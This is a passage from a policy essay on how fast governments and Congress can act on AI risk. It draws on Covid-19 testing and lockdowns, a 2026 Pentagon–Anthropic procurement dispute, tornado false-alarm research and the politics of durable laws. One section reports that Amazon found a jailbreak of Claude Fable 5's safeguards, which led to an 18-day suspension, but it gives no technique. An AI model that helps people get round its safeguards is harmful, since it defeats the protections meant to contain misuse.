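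Baumgartner and Jones's theory doesn't predict when a jump will come or which issue it will concern. A jump isn't necessarily an over-reaction, either. American military spending rose sharply in the early 1950s because the Korean War had begun. The budget data show only that governments change policy unevenly. Still, a plan that needs Congress to tighten AI rules a little every year goes against the usual pattern. People who have a careful bill ready when the issue gets attention may do better than people who start drafting only then.

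### Test kits in Seoul, lockdown in London

In May 2015, a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) into South Korea. It infected 186 people and killed 38, and a shortage of tests helped it spread between hospitals. The government then changed the law so that health officials could approve tests quickly in future emergencies, without the usual full review.

South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020. A week later, officials called about 20 companies to a meeting and promised fast approval for a working test. They approved the first one on 4 February, 15 days after the first case. By mid-March, laboratories could run more than 15,000 tests a day. Fewer than 300 South Koreans had died of the disease by the start of July.

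Fast testing was only one reason for that low number. South Korea also traced contacts and isolated patients, and its public was used to wearing masks. The United States found its first case at almost the same time and also had a law allowing emergency approval of tests. On 4 February, its Food and Drug Administration approved a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but many of the kits gave faulty results. Hospital laboratories also needed emergency approval to use their own tests, and the agency did not relax that requirement until 29 February. Both countries had the legal power to move quickly, but the way American officials used theirs left most laboratories waiting for a single test.

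In Britain, the government was slow to lock down against Covid-19 even after it had much of the evidence. By the weekend of 14 and 15 March 2020, officials in Downing Street understood that the existing plan would let the epidemic overwhelm hospitals, but Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not announce a lockdown until 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 that the government had done too little, too late. It cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier, on 16 March, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

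A team at Imperial College London had published nearly the same estimate in 2021. In its model, locking down a week earlier cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. That range corresponds to about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved.

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, disputes the assumption behind such figures. He worked backwards from dates of death and concluded that infections were probably falling before 23 March. He and Ernst Wit then reworked the Imperial model and found the same. If they are right, people had brought infections down by changing their behaviour voluntarily, and an earlier legal order would have saved fewer lives than estimated. The estimate also stops at 1 July, and some people who escaped infection in March would have caught the disease later, though by then doctors could treat it better.

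Hallett's inquiry also concluded that the government might have avoided a lockdown altogether if it had introduced milder measures sooner. Even critics who think the lockdown was unnecessary can accept that point. It suggests that a government that acts late on AI may have only drastic measures left, because milder ones no longer work.

British infections were doubling every three or four days, or about twice a week. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles twice in about nine months. Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law, a delay that would be unacceptable in a pandemic, although longer tasks don't necessarily mean more harm.

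### Acting without a vote

Legislatures can shorten the reaction lag by giving officials powers in advance, but officials may use them too widely or for another purpose. South Korea's reforms after MERS also let health officials collect data on infected people's phone locations and card payments. In March 2020, the country's human rights commission complained that the authorities were publishing more about patients' movements than they needed to.

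The 2026 dispute between the United States Department of War and Anthropic is a harder case. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and refused to let it use Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

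On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk under a 2018 procurement law. Three days later, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in their work for the department. Hegseth also designated the company under a second, narrower law.

Anthropic challenged both designations, and the two courts ruled differently. In August, a federal judge in California set aside the one made under the narrower law. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks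 counts as manipulation. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority also accepted that the department needed to act quickly and could hear the company's side afterwards. It found no evidence that the department had punished Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover sabotage and deception. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that under the majority's reading, the government could blacklist an ordinary software firm because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

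The department's timetable required its offices to finish removing Claude by 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. A later victory could not have kept the product in use in the meantime. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case.

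The dispute was about what the Pentagon buys, not whether a model was safe for the public, and it is unclear which reading of the 2018 law will prevail. But an emergency power must be worded broadly to cover dangers nobody has foreseen, and broad wording also lets an official use the power against a company he has quarrelled with. A law could keep the speed and reduce this risk by letting the official act at once but requiring him to show a court specific evidence within days.

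### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the government used another broad power to stop the public from using a model. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 model that had extra safeguards. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

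The two sides disagree about the reason. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor software flaws, all previously known. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

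The Commerce Department could act so quickly because it used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence and takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had assessed the risk itself and was not relying on a phone call.

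Lawyers doubted that the power extended this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who types a question into a model never receives the model itself, so the company may not have exported anything. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

The public cannot check how dangerous the jailbreak was, so it cannot tell whether this was a fast response or an over-reaction. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And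 Mythos 5*, 2026). The government might have removed a real danger in 18 days, or it might have taken a harmless product from Anthropic's customers and then accepted a face-saving promise.

The timing fits Baumgartner and Jones's pattern. The administration had relied mainly on voluntary cooperation until, in a single evening, it imposed what Ghaffary and Eastland call the most significant federal intervention so far in an AI company's operations. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't share their models voluntarily.

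Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a licensing framework with clear standards and a defined process. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a power to block dangerous models, but with protection against arbitrary decisions.

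### Do people stop listening after a false alarm?

Opponents of an early pause fear that if it seemed pointless, a second pause would be harder to achieve. Weather researchers have studied a similar worry for years, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

In a 2009 article, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the recent rate of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported survey results showing that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

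JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such link in a 2019 survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people would take shelter, perhaps because residents didn't know the rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are a firmer measure than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may also have more dangerous tornadoes or weaker houses, and statistical adjustments can miss some of these differences.

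Evacuating for a hurricane can take a family several days and cost hundreds of dollars. In 1996, officials in South Carolina ordered evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and, two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents and found that the first false alarm had made little difference to most people's decision about whether to leave for the second storm.

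How officials explain a warning can matter more than a small reduction in false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice more often when they were told the probability of frost, but not when there were slightly fewer false alarms. A government that paused AI because of a 30% chance of disaster could state that probability at the start, so the public would know it thought the disaster probably wouldn't happen.

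A needless pause would probably cause more resentment than a needless hour sheltering from a tornado. It would also be harder to recognise as needless. People know by the next morning whether a tornado came, but they may mistake a successful pause for a false alarm.

The British government made a related mistake in March 2020, when it delayed restrictions partly because its advisers warned that people would tire of them if they began too early. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that "behavioural fatigue" had no grounding in behavioural science. Most people followed the first lockdown for weeks.

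The worked example suggests when lost trust would outweigh the benefit of acting early. At p = 0.3, a weak government with an even chance of lifting a needless measure later saves 7.7 on average by acting early. Suppose a needless measure destroyed its ability to react to the next danger, so that x fell from 0.3 to zero. If that danger were just as likely and as large, waiting for it would cost 7.2 more. The first measure has a 70% chance of being needless, so the expected loss is about 5, and acting early would still be worthwhile. If the first measure were permanent, acting early would save only 3.5, which is less than the expected loss.

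Trust could also grow if people saw a pause work, though neither the tornado studies nor the hurricane interviews tested this. The Fable 5 case offers a little evidence. Anthropic thought the suspension was a mistake, yet its October draft bill would let federal authorities block dangerous models. But the company may support a narrow legal power because it was harmed by the use of a vague one.

### Measuring the response

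For each AI incident, regulators could also publish the dates when officials received the report, when they decided what to do (including nothing), and when any measure took effect. Waiting would look much safer if most serious cases led to a decision within a month or two. If reports usually sat for a year, the case for early action or automatic triggers would be stronger.

Researchers could repeat the Brazilian experiment with American state legislators by offering a random half of them a briefing on recent AI tests, then comparing the two groups' bills and votes over the next two years. Some briefings could give a narrow confidence interval and others a wide one. If legislators reacted the same way to both, more precise test results alone would not lead to better decisions.

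An exercise could measure the lag inside the executive branch. An outside group would give officials a realistic but invented CAISSI result and time how long they take to produce an order that government lawyers would sign. The group could also check the order for over-reaction, such as covering every foreign user because of one narrow flaw.

Pollsters could test whether needless restrictions make people less willing to support later ones by asking the same people, before and after each restriction, whether they would support another. A drop in support that lasted a year would strengthen the argument against an early pause, but one that lasted only weeks would not.

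The dispute over Fable 5 may be the easiest to settle, because Amazon's report and the June versions of the models presumably still exist. A reviewer acceptable to both sides could try the jailbreak on Fable 5, try to find the same flaws with the other models on sale at the time, and publish how much difference the jailbreak made.

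## How broad agreement on costly measures is reached, and whether it lasts

The Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 in one evening and restored it 18 days later, and Congress voted on neither decision. A restriction meant to last for years normally needs a law, and that law has to stay in force after the majority that passed it loses power.

### After the vote

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik traced American reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised groups. Several did not last. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax to 28% and ended many tax breaks. But the industries that lost their breaks still had lobbyists, and the committees that granted those breaks could grant new ones. Within seven years, Congress raised the top rate to 39.6%, and it kept adding new breaks.

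Airline deregulation did last. Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress lifted those controls and then abolished the board. New carriers entered the market, and the old ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Restoring regulation would have wiped out those investments, and no agency was left to run it. Patashnik concludes that reforms tend to last when they break up the institutions behind the old policy and give people reasons to invest in the new one.

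A bare majority can pass a costly law without broad agreement. The people it hurts know what they have lost and keep campaigning against it, while many supporters move on to other issues. If the majority then loses a few seats, the law can be reversed. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied US federal domestic programmes created since 1971 and reported in 2010 that programmes were more likely to be cut or ended as the party make-up of Congress grew less like that of the Congress that created them. A law passed with votes from both parties is less vulnerable to one party's defeat.

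Some laws that pass narrowly still survive. The Affordable Care Act passed the House in 2010 by 219 votes to 212, with no Republican votes. When Republicans tried to repeal much of it in 2017, they lost in the Senate by 51 to 49, partly because millions of people by then had insurance under the Act and did not want to lose it.

A pause on AI development would have no such defenders, and the companies would still have their data centres and lobbyists and be ready to resume.

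### Three costly laws

| | Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act (US) | Carbon price (Australia) | Climate Change Act (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to pass | House 328–72, Senate 86–11 (1988) | House 74–72, Senate 36–32 (2011) | Commons 463–3 (2008) |
| Who paid | Older people, especially the better-off | A few hundred large polluters and their customers | Nobody at first; later, energy users and taxpayers |
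| What changed | The people paying revolted | The opposition won an election | One of the main parties withdrew its support |
| Outcome | Repealed in 1989 | Repealed in 2014 | Still law, with pledges to repeal it |

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The 1988 Act limited what patients would have to pay for hospitals and doctors, and added cover for prescription drugs. To avoid adding to the deficit, Congress made the beneficiaries pay for all of it. Everyone paid a slightly higher premium, and about two in five also owed an income surtax of up to $800 in the first year. Many of them already had private insurance that covered much the same costs, and the surtax began before most of the drug cover did.

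In August 1989, angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, the chairman of the House tax-writing committee. That October, the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal the Act, and President George H. W. Bush signed the repeal in December, 17 months after Ronald Reagan had signed the Act into law.

The Australian law had a weak majority from the start. Before the 2010 election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised no carbon tax under her government. She then needed the Greens and independents to stay in office, and agreed to a carbon price of 23 Australian dollars per tonne from July 2012. Her government returned more than half the revenue to households, mostly through tax cuts and higher benefits. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned against the "carbon tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the law in July 2014.

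Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo of the Australian National University estimated that Australia's carbon price had cut emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes in two years. Abbott's government still repealed it but kept the tax cuts it had funded, so households that liked this compensation did not need to defend the carbon price to keep it.

Britain's Climate Change Act set an emissions target for 2050, required governments to adopt five-year limits well in advance, and created an independent committee to advise on them. It did not itself raise anyone's bills. In 2013, Matthew Lockwood, an energy policy researcher, warned that the Act had not yet created enough groups with an interest in keeping it. The Conservatives nevertheless kept it throughout their 14 years in office and tightened the target to net zero in 2019. In October 2025, their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to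 repeal the Act, saying that it made energy more expensive. Former Conservative prime minister Theresa May called the promise a "catastrophic mistake". Reform UK also wants to abandon the net zero target.

The size of the vote for a costly law was a poor guide to how long it lasted in these three cases, though they are too few to show how often such laws fail. The Medicare law passed with far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but it failed sooner than the Australian law, which passed by two votes. Members of Congress had agreed on the Medicare law without checking whether the people who would pay for it agreed too. The British consensus lasted much longer, at least partly because the costs came slowly.

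An AI law could copy the British approach by setting up an independent body now and leaving restrictions for later. That would probably be easier to pass than a pause, but the argument over who pays would return once a restriction was due.

### Ways to build agreement

Opponents are more likely to accept the facts if they helped to choose the people who establish them. In 2002, the British government asked three people to study the country's pensions. Adair Turner had led the main employers' organisation, Jeannie Drake was a trade unionist, and John Hills was an academic. Their first report, in 2004, set out the problem and made no recommendations. After a year of debate about those findings, they proposed a later state pension age and automatic enrolment in workplace pensions, with compulsory contributions from employers. Labour passed the laws, and the coalition that replaced it in 2010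 carried out the enrolment plan. The share of eligible employees saving in a workplace pension rose from 55% in 2012 to 88% in 2021.

In 2010, an American commission on the federal deficit failed to win enough votes from its own members to send its plan to Congress. It had 18 members, most of them serving politicians, and the plan needed 14 votes but got 11. The members largely agreed that the debt was a problem, but more fact-finding could not settle their disagreement about taxes and spending.

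For AI, a body like Turner's could include someone from a frontier company, someone from a group that wants a pause and an independent scientist. It could start with one narrow question, such as how much faster AI research has become. METR and Anthropic have worked together on that question, but campaigners for a pause and officials who oppose one did not help choose the investigators.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to deal with abortion, which its constitution had banned in almost all cases since 1983. The assembly had 99 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, and a judge as chair. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee largely agreed, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%.

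The close match between the assembly and the public suggests that the members were representative, but it doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly may have mattered more to politicians, who learnt that a question they had avoided for decades was safe to put to a vote. But an assembly's recommendation doesn't guarantee that voters will approve a change. Another assembly recommended changing what the constitution said about the family and women's duties in the home. The government reworded the proposals, and voters rejected both in March 2024, one by nearly three to one.

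Compensation can win over people who would otherwise fight a measure. From 1938, the United States limited tobacco production through quotas, which became valuable assets. Congress ended the quotas in 2004 and has not restored them. It compensated quota owners and growers with about $10 billion over ten years, paid for by tobacco companies.

Small payments spread over a whole population, as in Australia, seem to work less well than the large payment tobacco growers got for something they knew they had given up. Canada also returned most of its carbon charge to households, but Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that rebates had done little to raise support for carbon pricing there or in Switzerland, and that many people underestimated what they received. Canada dropped the charge on consumers in April 2025.

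Few members of Congress would want to pay AI companies directly, since some are worth more than a trillion dollars. But a rule can compensate them in other ways. The temporary pause that Lifland and colleagues describe would let companies keep selling their existing models and so keep most of their income. Congress could also help workers and towns that lose out when a company cancels a data centre.

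The last method is to begin with a small step that creates supporters for a larger one. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, announced the next year that it would stop making them. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a stricter treaty would enlarge that market. In 1990, governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay. Two years later, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

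New measurements of ozone loss also came out in 1988, so the first step wasn't the only reason for what followed. An audit requirement for frontier models might work similarly, by creating auditing firms with a reason to defend it and expertise that a stricter law could use. But DuPont could replace one product with another, while a company that has to stop developing models can only sell the ones it already has, which lose value as foreign models catch up.

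### The votes in Congress

The Democrats won both chambers in November by more than most forecasters expected. By 4 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 election (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, Time). The two undecided seats are both in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The Senate result was 56 to 44 (CBS News, 2026, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*). The 56 include two senators who are not Democrats but sit with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, Newsweek).

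A simple majority can pass a bill in either chamber, but the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate first. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
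| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 |

If Democrats won both Louisiana seats, they would need votes from 28 House Republicans instead of 30. The Senate is the harder chamber, since a quarter of its Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party, compared with about a sixth in the House.

These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill. If five Democratic senators refused, the override would need 16 Republicans, more than a third of the party's senators. Five Democrats could easily refuse to back a costly measure, since moderates such as Warner and Fetterman attacked the data-centre moratorium within hours.

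Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He expects the 67 needed to override a veto would be very hard to get at today's level of concern, or would mean weakening the bill until it was of little use. Congress overrode one of the ten vetoes Trump issued in his first term, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties wanted to pass whatever they thought of his objections.

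Wiblin therefore suggests putting AI provisions into bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as those that fund the government. He would start with money for CAISI. The Senate can also question or reject nominees for AI posts, and committees can make company staff testify under oath about unpublished safety tests and the computing power behind their next models. Hearings don't need the president's signature, and they would help Congress notice and interpret the evidence, but they could not stop a company from training a model.

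The same hurdles would protect an AI law once it had passed. A later Congress that wanted to repeal it would normally need 60 senators and a willing president. But Congress could still badly weaken the law without repealing it, because it approves agencies' funding each year and could cut the money that pays the enforcement staff.

### What voters want, and how much they care

In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, 19% said at about the right pace, and 16% chose the not-sure option (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In the Associated Press-NORC poll in September, 64% said "too fast", 8% "too slow" and 27% "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost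 the same after the summer's cyberattacks as before them.

About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans gave that answer in September. The parties were closer on human control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure it. Few thought either party was better at handling AI.

In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month, people wanted AI development to slow but very few wanted it to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. People can consistently want both a slowdown and a faster pace than China's if China slows down too, but a bill that restricted only American companies would force them to choose.

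Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But 28% wanted the industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

In July 2023, 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI development, according to a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law to slow it. One likely reason is that voters care more about other things.

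Wiblin writes that AI was not among the top three issues in the November election, and guesses that it was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans. But it mattered more locally in some places. CBS News' *Where Democrats won big in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that data centres were a major issue in the race for governor of Texas.

Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) cites an AP poll in which the cost of living and corruption were among voters' top concerns on election day. House Democrats have planned their first 100 days around living costs, health care and investigations of the administration, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. An AI bill will have to compete with these priorities for legislative time.

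The polls give little evidence of what people would give up. In a 2025 survey by the polling company Gallup for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question mentioned slower development but not a fall in share prices, a lost job or a Chinese lead. The Medicare Act also had many supporters until the people who would pay for it learnt how much it would cost them.

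### Where the parties agree

Support in both parties is strongest for measures that cost American companies the least or that target China. Wiblin believes majorities in both parties favor making companies protect their model weights from theft, tightening export controls and acting against chip smugglers. He sees signs of similar support for whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and "kill switches" that would let a company shut down its systems. Grassley, a Republican, wrote the whistleblower bill, and senators from both parties co-sponsored it.

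Independent evaluation and federal safety standards are less certain. The Associated Press reports that bipartisan drafts are circulating, but that lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws. Many Republicans and the companies want a federal law mainly because it would set a single national rule. Many Democrats don't want to give up California's law for a weaker federal one.

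One costly measure has sponsors from both parties. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to go through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them, but two sponsors are far short of 67 votes. The bills for a data-centre moratorium and a ban on superintelligence come from the left of the Democratic caucus, and neither has the support of both parties' leaders.

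Democrats could avoid the veto by writing something Trump would sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that they might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, keep electricity prices down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of those goals would slow the development of frontier models. Daniels added that it might be difficult to align with the framework while convincing voters that the law dealt with all their concerns.

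### Laws written after a shock

Wiblin expects that two-thirds of Congress will support a real slowdown only after another warning shot at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. The next one might be a cyberattack that interrupts everyday services or, at worst, a pandemic caused by AI. He wants people to draft the law now, while they have time to think, because he expects the politics to change in the weeks after the shock. Today's bills try to interfere with companies as little as possible, whereas an angry public might want interference for its own sake. Most of the legislators would be new to the subject, and they would need a simple message for voters, which he guesses would be "ban superintelligence".

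Leicht fears this moment because he expects the groups with the biggest lobbies to settle the details of a pause. The alliance against AI has already helped to block a federal override of state AI laws, but its members did not have to agree on anything else to do that. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a survey report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives him some support. When asked which worried them more, voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control. Congress might therefore turn even a carefully prepared draft into a law about jobs.

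The US drug law of 1962 is a good test because a bill had already been drafted. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States, and the Washington Post reported this on 15 July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had introduced a bill, but a committee had severely weakened it that June. After the article, Congress restored much of the bill and passed it with no votes against. President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article appeared.

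The new law made companies prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective and had already been kept off the American market under existing law. It came from Kefauver's bill, which supports Wiblin's view. But Kefauver had mainly wanted cheaper medicines, and Congress left out his plan to weaken drug patents. He had prepared the bill but could not choose which parts survived, which is what Leicht fears.

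The 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works is still in force, though economists still argue about whether it was a good law. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they had gained. Others replied that the fall had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs might not have worked. By 1984, the government had reviewed 3,443 medicines approved under the old rules and judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

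The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a less encouraging case. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. President George W. Bush signed the Act 35 days later, after votes of 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. In a 2005 article, the law professor Roberta Romano showed that several of its main rules were proposals that advocates had been promoting for years, and that most research at the time gave little reason to think they would work. The Securities and Exchange Commission had expected the new reports on financial controls to cost each company an average of about $91,000 a year, but large companies reported spending millions in the first year. In 2010, Congress exempted smaller companies from the audit of those controls.

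Both laws passed almost unanimously and have lasted, so a law passed quickly after a shock can be durable. In both cases, Congress used ideas that were already available, good or bad. Someone who expects a warning shot therefore has good reason to write a bill now and have opponents look for its mistakes, because few legislators will vote against it after the shock. The bill should also make sense if Congress passes only part of it. A pause that relied on a separate section for its export controls or its exit test could lose that section in the bargaining.

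Two laws are too few to say how often this goes well. Researchers could list every major federal law Congress passed within a year of a disaster since 1945 and record whether a full draft had existed beforehand, how much of it survived, and how soon Congress had to amend or repeal the result. They would also have to include disasters that led to no law. Wiblin's advice would look sound if laws with an existing draft needed fewer repairs than those written from scratch, but if they needed just as many, Leicht would have the better case for passing modest laws before anyone is angry.

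The new Congress will provide evidence sooner, because a vote on whistleblower protection or incident reporting would show whether two-thirds of both chambers can agree on even a measure that imposes little burden. For a more burdensome measure such as a pause, pollsters could describe a specific proposal to voters, including its length, the jobs that might be lost and the chance that China would catch up, and put the same questions to the same people every few months. If support held after people heard these drawbacks and after the next scandal had faded, that would be better evidence that a pause could last than even a large majority saying that AI is moving too fast.

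## Can an early measure be corrected or ended?

The hurdles that would protect an AI law from repeal would also make its mistakes hard to fix. Suppose Congress passed a pause with a computing threshold so low that it stopped harmless medical models. Raising the threshold would normally take 60 senators and the president's signature, the same as repealing the whole law. Even the law's supporters might prefer to leave the error in place, because opponents could use a repair bill to severely weaken the rest of the law.

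Early rules may also address the wrong danger. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write in The Regulatory Review that when steam trains were new, officials mainly feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, although exploding boilers were a much greater threat. A permanent speed limit would have slowed every journey without making the boilers stronger.

### Four ways to leave room for correction

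A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the United States, supporters then need 60 senators to keep the law, so 41 opponents can let it lapse, whereas opponents of a law without the clause need 60 senators to repeal it. The date may arrive before anyone knows whether the law works. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years. A 2004 study for the Justice Department found it too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime because so many older magazines were still in circulation. The ban expired that September.

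A scheduled review requires officials to reconsider a law while it stays in force, but they may change nothing or skip the review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and kept it for 30 years, while evidence grew that much smaller amounts harmed children. It cut the limit by 90% in 2008, after campaigners sued and a court ordered a review.

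Legislators can also let an agency change a threshold without a new law. But the agency may leave the threshold unchanged while the rule's effect changes over time. In 1972, the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The threshold was the same half a century later, when $10,000 bought far less, so the rule had become much stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it.

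A computing threshold that nobody updates would instead weaken over time. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition about every nine months. If frontier models improved at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about a tenth as many in two and a half years, and a fixed threshold would no longer stop it.

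The last device is for legislators to fix a goal and let officials adjust the terms for reaching it. But officials can keep the terms too loose to reach the goal. The Clean Water Act of 1972 set a national goal of ending the discharge of pollutants into rivers and other navigable waters by 1985, and regulators still issue permits for such discharges.

### Tightening a treaty without ratifying it again

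The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the best-known success for this last approach. Under the treaty, expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Member countries can then change the timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers. They seek consensus but can decide by a vote. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

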